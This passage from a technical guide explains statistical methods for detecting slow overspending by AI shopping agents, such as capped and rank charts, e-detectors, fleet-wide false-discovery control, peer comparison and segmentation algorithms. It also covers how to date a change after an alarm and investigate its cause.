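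Dollar amounts are too skewed for λ = 0.05 to be enough. Their running average would still have a skewness of about 1.3, which is higher than that of exponential data averaged at λ = 0.2, where the wait for a false alarm more than halved. Reducing the skewness to that of exponential data averaged at λ = 0.05 would take a λ of about 0.005, which means a memory of roughly 200 purchases.

### Capping, ranks and shares

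The simplest remedy is to cap each standardised value, for instance at ±2, before the chart adds it to the running total. The case of ten then counts as 2 instead of 23. With bell-curve data, this cap loses about 1% of the information.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, use a more elaborate version of capping. They keep a running estimate of the mean and limit how far any single value can pull it. Their method signals a change when the confidence intervals for the means before and after some point no longer overlap. They prove that it keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a chosen level for any distribution, provided the owner knows an upper bound on the variance and a range that contains the mean. They found that specialised methods do better on yes/no data and on single measurements with light tails.

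A rank-based chart replaces each purchase with its rank among the baseline purchases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely whatever the shape of the distribution, so with a large baseline the same decision limit works for any kind of data. A sign chart records only whether a purchase is above the baseline median. The owner can also choose a threshold higher than the median and use the CUSUM for yes/no data to track the share of purchases above it. For example, about 2.3% of the agent's ordinary purchases are more than 22% above the reference price.

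All these methods discard information about how large a purchase is, which matters when the overspending comes from a few purchases. The table compares two ways of overspending by 5%. Either every price rises by 5%, or one purchase in 20 costs double. The delays are approximate and assume reference prices, ordinary scores that follow a bell curve, a chart tuned to each change and one false alarm per 10,000 purchases.

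| What the chart adds up | Delay when every price rises by 5% | Delay when one purchase in 20 costs double |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 51 | 70 |
| The score capped at ±2 | 52 | 540 |
| Rank among baseline purchases | 55 | 700 |
| Whether it is above the median | 80 | 1,480 |
| Whether it is over 22% above the reference | 160 | 130 |

Capping and ranks barely slow detection when the overspending is spread evenly, but they make it about ten times slower when the overspending is concentrated. The uncapped score looks best in both columns only because the table assumes a record without mistakes. If 1% of purchases were case-of-ten mistakes, its delay for an even rise would be the 225 purchases calculated above, while the rank chart would still need fewer than 60. A capped chart and a count of purchases far above the reference price complement each other well, and the owner can run both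 if each limit is strict enough to keep the combined false-alarm rate acceptable.

### How much contamination hides

The owner could also compare robust averages, which a few extreme values can't move far. To compute one of these, the median of means, the owner splits 50 purchases into five groups of ten, averages each group and takes the median of the five averages. One case-of-ten mistake raises one group's average by 0.23 but hardly moves the median.

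Robust averages can't fully solve the problem, because a real change may look just like the mistakes. In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest shift that any method can detect. In their model, each transaction has a chance of at most ε of being arbitrary, and its value may even be chosen to mislead the chart. The rest follow an ordinary distribution, and the task is to notice when its mean changes.

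If up to a fraction ε of the record may be arbitrary, and the ordinary transactions are only known to have a finite variance, no method can reliably detect shifts below the order of √ε standard deviations, however long it runs. At ε = 1%, this limit is of the order of 0.1. For example, suppose one purchase in 100 starts to cost 10 standard deviations more than before, which is 2.7 times its reference price. The mean rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 standard deviations. But the expensive purchases could all be mistakes, and more data would not rule this out, because they would still make up only 1% of the record.

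The theorem itself gives a limit of √(ε/2), or about 0.07 at ε = 1%. The theorem applies to every method whose chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most α. If a shift is below the limit, any such method has, in the worst case, at least a 1 − α chance of never signalling. The 5% overspending has a δ of 0.049 on the chart of logarithms, which is below the limit, and a δ of 0.49 with reference prices, which is well above it.

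This limit is for the worst case, and knowing more about the ordinary purchases lowers it. If their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the limit is of the order of ε√ln(1/ε), or about 0.02 at ε = 1%. The 5% overspending might then be detectable even on the chart of logarithms.

For small shifts above the limit, the delay grows in proportion to 1/δ², the same order as with well-behaved data. But beyond a certain size, a bigger shift no longer shortens the delay, because a single enormous purchase could always be a mistake. With 1% contamination, the chance that three purchases in a row are all arbitrary is at most one in a million, so a short run of enormous purchases is much stronger evidence than a single one.

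Detection delays of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. Tang and colleagues' procedure compares the first s purchases with the latest s, for many values of s, using medians when s is small and a robust mean when it is large. Suppose the owner allows a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and the record contains 1,000 purchases. With the settings from the proof for finite variance, the procedure uses medians when s is below 455, and the medians must differ by at least five standard deviations to raise an alarm. A smaller shift therefore can't cause an alarm until s reaches at least 455, whereas the ordinary CUSUM needs about 51 purchases to detect the 5% overspender. Tang and colleagues give separate guidance on thresholds for practical use.

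The procedure also requires the owner to state ε and how heavy the tails are. An audit of receipts gives only a rough estimate of ε. Two mistakes in 200 receipts suggest 1%, but the true rate could easily be 0.3% or 3%.

### E-detectors: betting against the baseline

The methods above limit the influence of large purchases. An e-detector instead uses the full amounts and guarantees a false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) build one by imagining a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets that spending has risen. The bets must be fair or unfavourable while nothing has changed, so the bettor's expected wealth is at most one dollar whenever they stop. The bettor's wealth over time is called an e-process, and a large value is evidence that the baseline no longer holds. The likelihood ratio in a CUSUM is one example of an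 e-process, but an e-process doesn't require a formula for the distribution.

For purchase amounts, each transaction multiplies the bettor's wealth by:

1 + stake × (amount / baseline mean − 1)

The stake is a fraction between 0 and 1, chosen before the purchase. With a baseline mean of $40 and a stake of 0.05, a $60 purchase multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a $20 purchase by 0.975. If purchases average $40 or less, the multiplier averages 1 or less, however skewed the amounts are.

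One bettor isn't enough, because a bettor who starts early may lose most of the dollar before spending changes. The e-detector therefore adds a new bettor with a new dollar at every transaction and tracks their combined wealth, M:

M = multiplier × (previous M + 1)

M starts at zero. With a stake of 0.05, purchases of $60, $20 and $100 take it to 1.03, 1.97 and 3.20. The chart signals when M reaches a level A, and the mean wait for a false alarm is then at least A transactions. The proof is short:

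1. If the first alarm comes at transaction N, the bettors have put in N dollars by then.
2. Each dollar is worth at most one dollar on average when the betting stops, so the mean of M at the alarm is at most the mean of N.
3. M is at least A at the alarm, so the mean of N is at least A.

An owner who wants at most one false alarm per 10,000 purchases on average can therefore set A to 10,000 without a simulation or a table. But the owner has to compare M with the number of transactions so far. If every purchase cost exactly $40, M would equal that number and reach 10,000 at the ten-thousandth purchase.

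The purchases can depend on one another, but the expected amount of each, given the earlier ones, must never exceed the baseline mean. The guarantee would fail if ordinary purchases averaged $48 in December, or if the baseline mean were set too low. With 2,500 baseline purchases, the standard error of the mean is about $1.05. To be 90% sure of not setting the baseline too low, the owner would have to add about $1.34 to the estimate, which is two-thirds of the $2 excess the chart is meant to detect.

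Shin and colleagues work through the case where amounts lie between known limits, as they do when each purchase is capped. They use the upper limit to work out which stakes could be useful. With the agent's $1,000 cap and the best stake for a 5% rise, about 0.03, the largest possible purchase multiplies the combined wealth by about 1.7, so it can't trigger an alarm unless M is already more than half the alarm threshold.

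If the owner knows the baseline mean, the e-detector takes roughly 2,400 purchases to detect the 5% overspending in dollar amounts, compared with 2,000 for the CUSUM, which assumed a bell curve. With reference prices, the guarantee lengthens the delay by a larger proportion, from 51 purchases to about 140. The bettor has to allow for a price of zero, which keeps the stake far below its best value, even though real prices stay close to the reference. If the owner counts every discount deeper than 20% as exactly 20%, both in the baseline and afterwards, the bettor can safely stake nearly five times as much, and the delay drops to about 60 purchases.

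The best stake depends on the size of the rise, which the owner doesn't know. As with the mixture charts for shifts of unknown size, the owner can average several e-detectors with different stakes and keep the guarantee. Using the highest e-detector at each moment instead would generally break the guarantee.

Shin and colleagues tested such an average on yes/no data in which the share of ones rose from 50% to 60%. A sign chart would record the same rise if bell-curve data shifted by about 0.25 standard deviations. They aimed for one false alarm per 500 observations and repeated each simulation 5,000 times. A CUSUM given the new share in advance had a worst average delay of 91 observations, compared with 124 for a GLR chart that had to estimate it. The e-detector did well by comparison and was faster than the CUSUM for late changes. It used the guaranteed limit of 500, whereas the researchers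 had to find the other charts' limits by simulation.

### Limiting early false alarms

A long average wait for a false alarm doesn't rule out a high chance of an early one. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, also show that if nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm within the first m transactions is at most m/A. The bettors have put in at most m dollars by then, so their combined wealth averages at most m dollars and can reach A in at most a fraction m/A of cases. With A = 10,000 and 1,200 purchases a year, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 12%.

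A stricter version limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. Each new bettor receives a smaller sum than the last, so together they never put in more than one dollar. The chart signals when their combined wealth reaches 1/α, and if there is no change, the chance that it ever signals is at most α. However, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For the 5% overspender with reference prices, 1,000 normal purchases before the change and α = 5%, the main term in the delay is about 120 purchases, nearly 100 of which are due to the shrinking sums.

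Saha and Ramdas also remove the need to know the baseline mean. Their chart calculates the combined wealth for every possible baseline and uses the smallest result, so it signals only when no constant mean fits the whole record. They simulated bell-curve data with A = 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation after 500 observations. Their chart detected the shift after about 17 more observations, compared with 28 for an earlier method based on confidence intervals and about 10 for a CUSUM with a known baseline. They didn't test smaller shifts in this experiment. Like the GLR search, the exact version needs more computing as the record grows.

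In another of their experiments, a shift in bounded data took longer to detect when the data varied more. The mean rose from a known value of 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the alarm level was 100,000. The median delay was 153 observations when the new values were all 0 or 1, and 28 when they clustered around 0.5. The same chart handled both cases without needing to be set for how variable the data were.

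When the baseline is unknown and the chance of ever giving a false alarm must be limited, no method can reliably detect a change that comes after a very short record. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper limit on the chance of ever detecting it. If the 5% overspending begins after five normal purchases and α is 5%, that chance is at most 43%, even with reference prices and however long the overspending continues.

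## Watching many agents or many measures at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 shopping agents, each on a chart with one false alarm per 10,000 transactions. If each agent makes 100 purchases a month, a single chart gives a false alarm about every eight years, but the 1,000 charts together give ten a month. The rates add up because the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. As Xie and Siegmund (2013) note in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, the shortest of many independent exponential waits is also exponential, and with 1,000 charts its mean is one-thousandth of a single chart's.

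As with a single chart, most alarms are false when real shifts are rare. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, calculate that if one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a method correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones, about 91 of every 100 records it flags will be legitimate.

### Stricter limits, false discoveries and ranked lists

The company can raise every chart's decision limit. For the whole fleet to give only one false alarm in the time each agent makes 10,000 transactions, each chart can give only one per 10 million transactions. With reference prices, the higher limit lengthens the delay in detecting the 5% overspender from about 51 purchases to 109. With logarithms alone, the delay grows from about 1,525 purchases to 7,045, or nearly six years.

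A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, examines all the agents together, for instance once a month. Each agent needs a p-value, the probability of a chart reading at least as high as its own if nothing had changed. A CUSUM can supply one. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, use the fact that an unchanged stream's CUSUM, measured in units of log likelihood ratio, stands at a or higher with a probability of at most e^(−a). The company can therefore use e^(−a) as a cautious p-value. It then flags the k agents with the smallest p-values, choosing the largest k for which the k-th smallest satisfies:

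p-value ≤ target rate × k / number of agents

With 1,000 agents and a target rate of 10%, a lone overspender is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0001 or lower, which requires a CUSUM of about 9.2. If 20 agents qualify together, a p-value of 0.002 is enough, which requires a CUSUM of about 6.2. When overspending is 5%, measured against reference prices, detection takes roughly 74 purchases for a lone agent and 49 for one of 20, plus the wait for the next review. If no agent has changed, each review has at most a 10% chance of flagging anybody.

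The procedure assumes that the agents are independent or tend to move together. The company can drop this assumption by using e-detectors whose bettors never put in more than one dollar in total. It then flags k agents if each one's bettors hold at least 10,000/k dollars. Both guarantees apply to each review separately, not to a whole year of reviews.

A company with a fixed number of reviewers can rank the agents instead. Bolton and Hand describe giving every account a suspicion score and investigating the accounts whose scores are highest or have risen suddenly. An agent's CUSUM can serve as the score. Ten reviews a month for 1,000 agents is one review per 10,000 purchases, so the delay is roughly that of a single chart with one false alarm per 10,000 purchases. For the 5% overspender with reference prices, that is 51 purchases. With only one review a month, it would be about 70. These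 figures assume that the reviewers spread their reviews over the month and reset an agent's sum when they find nothing wrong. Without the reset, the same innocent agents could stay at the top of the list for months.

Ranking keeps the reviewers' workload constant, but the share of alarms that are genuine can still vary. If no agent has drifted, the reviewers still investigate ten agents a month, and if 50 start drifting at once, some will wait about five months for a review.

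### Pooling agents that share a shift

When agents have a common cause of overspending, such as an update to the model they all use, the company can detect it much sooner by averaging them. In each round, every agent makes one purchase, and the program adds the average of the standardised values to a single CUSUM. The average of m independent values has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so a shared shift of δ becomes larger relative to the random variation:

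pooled shift = δ × √m = 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22

With one false alarm per 10,000 rounds, the pooled chart detects the shift after about 180 purchases by each agent, compared with about 1,480 for one agent alone. If each agent makes 100 purchases a month, detection takes less than two months instead of 15. Pooling requires more purchases in total, about 3,600 across the 20 agents, partly because the pooled chart is stricter, with one false alarm per 200,000 purchases.

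The gain is smaller if the agents' purchases tend to be expensive or cheap at the same time, as they might be when a large supplier holds a sale. With a correlation of ρ between any two agents, the formula becomes:

pooled shift = δ × √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

For 20 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the pooled shift is 0.16 and the delay is about 305 purchases per agent. Adding agents helps less and less, since the pooled shift can never exceed δ/√ρ. At a correlation of 0.05, even 1,000 agents can't do better than 20 independent ones. If the company ignored the correlation and set the limit for 20 independent agents, false alarms would come about every 1,100 rounds instead of every 10,000.

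Averaging across agents works badly when only one has changed. If one of 20 independent agents shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.11 of its own standard deviation. Even a pooled chart tuned to that movement would need about 515 rounds to detect it, while the agent's own chart would need 49 purchases.

### When an unknown few have changed

A company rarely knows how many of its agents have changed. A separate chart for each agent suits a change in one agent, but *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) notes that separate charts perform poorly when many streams change. Several methods are designed to handle both cases.

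*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) adds up the CUSUMs of all the streams and signals when the total passes a limit. Because each CUSUM resets at zero, normal agents can't cancel out the evidence from drifting ones, as they would in a plain average. The changes don't have to start together, which is useful when agents meet a new sales pitch on different days. Mei proved that in the limit of very rare false alarms, this method has the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected streams. At ordinary false-alarm rates, however, noise in the unaffected CUSUMs can hide a change in just a few streams.

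Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise with a mixture method. For each possible starting point, the program calculates every stream's GLR score, the log likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rise. It then assumes that each stream has changed with probability p₀ and converts the score into a contribution:

contribution = ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^score)

With p₀ at 10%, a score of 1 contributes 0.16, while a score of 8 contributes 5.7. For each starting point, the program adds up the contributions, and it signals if any total passes the limit. Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams with one false alarm per 5,000 steps and a shift of one standard deviation. The table gives their mean delays in steps.

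| Streams that shifted | Highest single GLR score | Mixture, p₀ = 10% | Sum of CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The mixture is the fastest of the three in every row but the first. It isn't very sensitive to p₀, and Xie and Siegmund found that setting p₀ somewhat too high hurts performance less than setting it too low.

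Liu and colleagues get a similar benefit with much less computing, because their method keeps only one running sum per stream, whereas the mixture has to search past starting points. They subtract a fixed amount from each stream's CUSUM, set negative results to zero, and add everything up. In the same kind of simulation, subtracting 4.6 gave a delay of 25.2 steps when one stream had shifted and 8.4 when ten had, compared with 52.1 and 8.7 for a plain sum of CUSUMs.

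These simulated shifts are large compared with slow overspending. When Xie and Siegmund reduced the shift to 0.7, most delays roughly doubled, as the 1/δ² rule predicts. By the same rule, 5% overspending against reference prices would take about four times as long to detect as the table shows. Their program also looked back at most 200 steps, which limits how small a shift it can find. In 200 steps, ten agents with a shift of 0.05 would supply only about 2.5 units of evidence, far below the mixture's limit of 19.5. To find such shifts, a company would need a window of thousands of purchases. For overspending that grows gradually, *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends the mixture to gradual drifts in an unknown subset of streams.

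### Comparison with peers

All these simulations assume independent streams, and Liu and colleagues suggest using a model to remove shared patterns before monitoring what remains. A simple way is to subtract the average score of similar agents from each agent's score. If market prices rise by 3% for everybody, the difference doesn't change.

Detecting 5% overspending with reference prices takes 51 purchases. Subtracting the average score of 20 independent peers raises this delay only slightly, to about 53, because the average has little error. If the agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the subtraction lowers the delay to about 30 by removing variation the agents share.

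Banks have used the same idea on card accounts. The textbook chapter *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection* explains that the norm for an account can be other customers' behaviour, the customer's own past, or both. Peer group analysis, which Bolton and Hand introduced in 2001, compares an account with others that behaved similarly in the past. Break-point analysis compares an account's recent transactions with its earlier ones. Bolton and Hand report that a customer's cumulative card spending often rises in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump or change of slope merits investigation. A line only 5% steeper would be hard to see by eye at first.

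Hand and his colleagues later tested peer groups on real card data. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, took about 4,000 accounts with more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. Criminals defrauded 6% of them in the fourth. The method had four steps:

1. It divided the earlier record into eight periods and summarised each by the average amount, the number of transactions and how widely the account spread its spending over types of merchant.
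2. It chose as peers the accounts whose summaries had been most similar.
3. Every midnight in the fourth month, it summarised each account's latest seven days in the same way and compared them with those of its 100 closest active peers.
4. It flagged accounts that lay too far from their peers' average.

Weston and colleagues concluded that some accounts track one another closely enough to reveal fraud, including fraud that doesn't stand out from the whole population. They warn that peer groups don't work for every account, and they measure how closely each group has followed its target account. Fraud among the peers can distort the comparison, so one version of the method leaves out peers that have strayed from their own groups. The experiment tested the method on card fraud with a seven-day memory, so it doesn't show how well peer groups detect a lasting 5% rise. To detect such a rise, the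 owner should run a CUSUM on the differences between the account and its peer group.

Peer comparison cannot detect a drift that all the agents share. If an update to a common model makes every agent overspend by 5%, the difference between each agent and its peers stays at zero. If the update reaches an agent and half of its peers, the difference rises by only half as much, and a chart tuned to the full 5% would take about 220 purchases to signal instead of 53. A company should also chart the whole fleet's pooled spending against outside reference prices, or include peers that run on a different model.

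### Several measures on one agent

An owner who charts one agent's prices, purchase counts and seller shares separately has to raise each chart's alarm threshold, as when running several CUSUMs side by side. If each of the three charts is allowed only one false alarm per 30,000 transactions, detecting the 5% overspender using reference prices takes about 60 purchases instead of 51. In return, the owner knows which measure set off the alarm.

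A multivariate chart combines the measures into one number. Weston and colleagues did this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from its usual centre while allowing for the usual spread and correlations. For two measures that lie a and b standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of ρ, the distance d is given by:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

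The distance is large when the measures depart from their usual relationship, even if neither is unusual alone. The log of a purchase's amount and the log of its reference price normally rise and fall together. If the agent pays 5% more for the same items, the log amount shifts by only 0.049 standard deviations and the reference price doesn't shift. Under the running example's assumptions, the combined shift is 0.49, the same as on the chart of relative prices. Dividing by a reference price is therefore a simple way to use the correlation.

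Combining measures also helps when several shift slightly at once. If three uncorrelated measures each shift by 0.1, their combined shift is 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17. If every transaction includes all three measures, a CUSUM tuned to that combination would detect the shift after about 270 transactions. A separate chart for each measure would take about 810 on average, though the first of the three would usually signal well before that.

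The figure of 270 applies only if the owner knows in advance which combination to look for. A chart for detecting shifts in any direction needs a higher limit. For three measures with bell-curve variation, the limit on the distance has to be about 3.76 to give the same false-alarm rate as limits of ±3 on one measure. The distance also doesn't distinguish a fall in spending from a rise, and it doesn't take earlier transactions into account. To detect small lasting shifts, the owner can calculate an EWMA of each measure and then the distance of those averages, which statisticians call a multivariate EWMA.

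The multivariate chart also requires a longer baseline, because the owner has to estimate correlations as well as means and standard deviations. Five measures require 20 estimates, ten of which are correlations. Separate charts are therefore better for forms of overspending the owner can name in advance, and a multivariate chart is worth adding when the record is long and the measures normally move together.

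## Dating the change and finding its cause after an alarm

An alarm raises three questions for the owner: whether spending changed, when it changed, and whether the change goes against what the owner wants. The charts address only the first, and they can be wrong. The record also contains some evidence about the date, but it can't settle the third question, because an agent that pays 5% more for no good reason produces the same numbers as one whose owner asked for faster delivery.

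Purchases made after the alarm are the best check on whether the change is real, because they did not contribute to the alarm. When each purchase is compared with a reference price, the average of the next 100 purchases has a standard error of about 1%, small enough to distinguish a 5% rise from a false alarm. With logarithms but no reference prices, the standard error is about 10%, so another month of data adds little.

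The later purchases also give a less biased estimate of the size of the shift. In *Detecting A Single Change-point*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) simulated records with a shift of half a standard deviation halfway through. With 100 values, their test detected the shift about half the time and overestimated its size by 62%, because it tended to detect the shift when random variation made it look larger. With 400 values, the test nearly always detected the shift, and the overestimate fell to 7.4%.

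### Estimating when the shift began

The simplest estimate of when the shift began is the first transaction after the CUSUM was last at zero. In the example with 11 purchases, it was last at zero after the fourth, so the estimated start is the fifth.

The maximum likelihood estimate is instead the start time that makes the recorded values most probable. Watson and colleagues show that, for a shift of known size, this start comes right after the lowest point of the cumulative sum without resets to zero. A CUSUM that has signalled was last at zero at that lowest point, so the two estimates agree if the shift has the size the chart was tuned for.

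If neither the old level nor the new one is known, the program can compare the averages on either side of each possible start. With m standardised values before the start and n in total, the score is:

score = [m × (n − m) / n] × (average after − average before)²

For the 11 purchases, the score is highest with four purchases before the change: (4 × 7 / 11) × (1.33 − 0.05)² ≈ 4.2. The estimated start is again the fifth purchase.

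The date is less certain than the agreement makes it look. For a shift of one standard deviation, a start at the third purchase is 74% as likely as a start at the fifth. If all 11 starts were equally plausible beforehand, the fifth would have a probability of 31%, and a 90% range would run from the second purchase to the seventh.

An EWMA chart also estimates when the shift began, as the first purchase after its average was last below the baseline. With λ = 0.133, the average was last below the baseline after the second purchase, so the estimated start is the third. Pignatiello and Samuel compared the estimates built into both charts with maximum likelihood, and recommend maximum likelihood after an alarm on either chart.

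The last time the sum was at zero is a particularly unreliable estimate of when a shift began if the chart is tuned to the wrong shift size. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, simulated charts tuned to a shift of 0.5. When the actual shift was 1.25 and began after 100 transactions, the estimated start was about six transactions too early on average. The sum is often above zero by chance when a shift begins, and a large shift then keeps it from returning to zero. A shift smaller than expected makes the estimate too late, by about 14 transactions for a shift of 0.4 on the same chart, according to Wu's approximation.

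Other kinds of data need other ways to estimate the date of a change. For a chart of shares, such as the share of purchases from one seller, Emura and Ho (2016) propose an alternative to both the last zero and maximum likelihood, and find it less biased in simulations. To measure the uncertainty in the date, they simulate many records with the estimated change and date the change in each one. For spending that crept up instead of jumping, *Estimating the Change Point of the Process Fraction Non‐conforming* (2006) gives a method that assumes only that the change keeps going in one direction. It dates such changes better than the method for sudden jumps does.

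### Why the date stays uncertain

Moving the estimated start m transactions away from the true one lowers the log likelihood ratio by mδ²/2 on average, but chance can raise or lower it by about δ√m. If the shift δ is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 100 transactions, the average drop is 0.5 and the chance variation is 1.0, so the wrong start can easily have a higher ratio than the true one. The average drop exceeds the chance variation only when m is several times 1/δ².

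Wu's formula gives an average error of about 3/δ² transactions for a CUSUM tuned to the right shift size. Squaring the errors before averaging gives more weight to occasional large ones. Enikeeva (2011), in *On two estimates related to the change-point problem*, cites a mean squared error of 26/δ⁴ for maximum likelihood, or a root mean squared error of about 5.1/δ². The table gives the average error and two ranges calculated from the same large-sample theory.

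| Shift (δ) | Half of estimates are within | Average error | 90% of estimates are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (5% with reference prices) | 6 purchases | 13 purchases | 32 purchases |
| 0.1 | 150 | 300 | 770 |
| 0.049 (5% with logarithms) | 630 | 1,260 | 3,200 |

At 100 purchases a month, an owner who has reference prices can usually date the change to within ten days. If the owner uses logarithms instead, the 90% range extends more than two and a half years in each direction. The last row is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes a long record on both sides of the change, but the alarm comes after about 1,525 purchases.

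Waiting for more data barely improves the estimated date of the change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found similar errors with 100 and 400 values, because the values closest to the change contain most of the information about its timing. They state that the error is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the size of the shift, but their example supports 1/δ². When they doubled the shift and used a quarter of the data, the error stayed the same as a fraction of the record's length, so it fell to a quarter when measured in transactions. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) also gives a confidence interval whose width is proportional to 1/δ².

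The average of all possible starts, weighted by their likelihoods, is a slightly better estimate. It reduces the typical error by about 14%, according to the results Enikeeva cites. In the 11-purchase example, this average is 4.4. The range of plausible dates is still more useful to an owner than any single date.

### Dividing the whole record into segments

A chart that has just signalled assumes one recent change. Over several years, an agent's spending may have risen, fallen and risen again, and the owner may want to date all the changes at once. Segmentation methods divide the record into stretches with a constant average and minimise:

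total cost = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of changes

For standardised values, a segment's cost can be the sum of the squared differences between its values and their average. Every extra change lowers the total cost, so without the penalty β the best fit would put each purchase in its own segment.

Binary segmentation finds the single split that most improves the fit. If the improvement exceeds the penalty β, it keeps the split and repeats the search within each part. This is fast, but it never revises an earlier decision and can miss a temporary rise. Suppose the middle 200 of 600 purchases cost 5% more, measured against reference prices, and β is 12.8. One split at either end of the expensive stretch improves the fit by only about 8 on average, so the method often stops without making a split. Two splits together would improve it by about 32, which exceeds their combined penalty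 of 25.6.

PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, finds the division with the lowest total cost. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, build it on a recursion. If F(s) is the lowest total cost for the first s purchases, then:

F(s) = lowest value, over all t before s, of [F(t) + cost of purchases t + 1 to s + β]

Here t is the last purchase before the latest change. The recursion starts with F(0) = −β, so that the first segment carries no penalty. Checking every t becomes slow on a long record, so PELT deletes a candidate t as soon as:

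F(t) + cost of purchases t + 1 to s ≥ F(s)

From then on, placing the latest change after s is at least as good as placing it after t, whatever the later purchases look like, so the deletions don't affect the result. If changes keep occurring as the record grows, computing time grows only in proportion to the record's length.

PELT and binary segmentation can disagree substantially. Killick and colleagues used both to divide more than seven years of Atlantic wave-height measurements into calmer and rougher periods. With the same penalty, PELT found 17 changes and binary segmentation found six. Binary segmentation found none between 2008 and 2012, despite the yearly cycle of winter storms.

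The penalty determines how many changes either method reports. Two common choices are 2p and p × ln(n), where p is the number of extra quantities each change adds and n is the number of purchases. A change in the average adds two quantities, its position and the new level, so with 1,200 purchases the penalties are 4 and 14.2. The lower penalty would probably find a change in most records that have none. With the higher one, a 5% rise halfway through the year stands out if the owner has reference prices, because allowing for the rise improves the fit score by about 71. With logarithms instead, the improvement is only 0.7, so any penalty low enough to find the rise would also produce many false changes.

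When purchases depend on one another, the penalty needs to be higher, because a run of similar values can look like a new level. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also show that false changes tend to appear near the beginning or end of a record. Requiring a minimum segment length removes many of them. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) is about that search. The owner can use the extension to see which changes remain as the penalty rises.

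### How well the algorithms match human judgement

van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, tested 14 algorithms on 37 real series, including oil prices, business inventories and the flow of the Nile. Five people marked the abrupt changes in each series, from a pool of eight data scientists and machine-learning researchers. The plots had no names, dates or values, so that the annotators couldn't rely on their knowledge of history. The annotators mostly agreed with one another. On simulated series with a known change, those who marked the change were nearly always within three steps of it.

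The researchers tested each algorithm with its default settings. They also tested it with many combinations of settings and kept the best score for each series. They counted a detection as correct if it was within five steps of a labeled change. The table gives average F1 scores (1 is perfect) for series with one measure.

| Algorithm | Default settings | Best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
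| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Adams and MacKay's Bayesian method | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| At most one change | 0.653 | 0.773 |
| Always "no change" | 0.645 | 0.645 |

With default settings, no algorithm was significantly better than always answering "no change". That answer scores well partly because the benchmark counts the start of every series as a change, which gives every algorithm one correct detection. Many algorithms also reported changes that no annotator had marked. The right-hand column shows how much the settings matter, but an owner can't reach those scores in practice because choosing the best settings required the annotators' answers.

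PELT's exact minimisation brought no advantage over binary segmentation here, so a lower value of the objective function doesn't necessarily mean a division that people would recognise. The benchmark is also weak evidence about slow overspending, because the annotators marked changes they could see, and a 5% rise in purchase amounts would be invisible to them. An owner can choose a more relevant penalty by using the same artificial 5% rises used to test a chart.

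### Checking the causes in order

A date narrows the search for a cause, but it can suggest a false one. Van den Burg and Williams criticise researchers who defend a detected change by finding a known event near it. Even with reference prices, the 90% range covers about 64 purchases, or nearly three weeks. If the owner adjusts an instruction, a supplier changes a price or a tool receives an update about once a week, some event will usually fall inside that range by chance, so a matching date is only a reason to test whether the event was the cause.

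The table lists the causes in a sensible order to investigate them. The owner can check most of the early ones from existing records, but the last one requires an experiment and is easy to confuse with the others.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks or instructions | Compare spending within each type of task, and rerun old tasks with the old and new instructions | The rise disappears within task types, or appears only with the new instructions |
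| Price rises | Compare the prices paid with current prices from other sellers | Other sellers' prices rose by as much |
| Model or tool update | Compare updated agents with agents that kept the old version | Only the updated agents spend more |
| Change in the owner's needs | Trace the extra or dearer purchases to the requests behind them | The owner asked for more or better goods |
| Faulty data | Check a sample of records against receipts and bank statements | The amounts, units or number of purchases don't match |
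| Change in how the agent chooses | Rerun old tasks with saved copies of the old listings | The agent now picks dearer options from the same listings |

Several causes can act at once, so finding one doesn't rule out others. If market prices explain 2 percentage points of a 5% rise, the other 3 still need an explanation.

### Splitting the rise into price, quantity and mix

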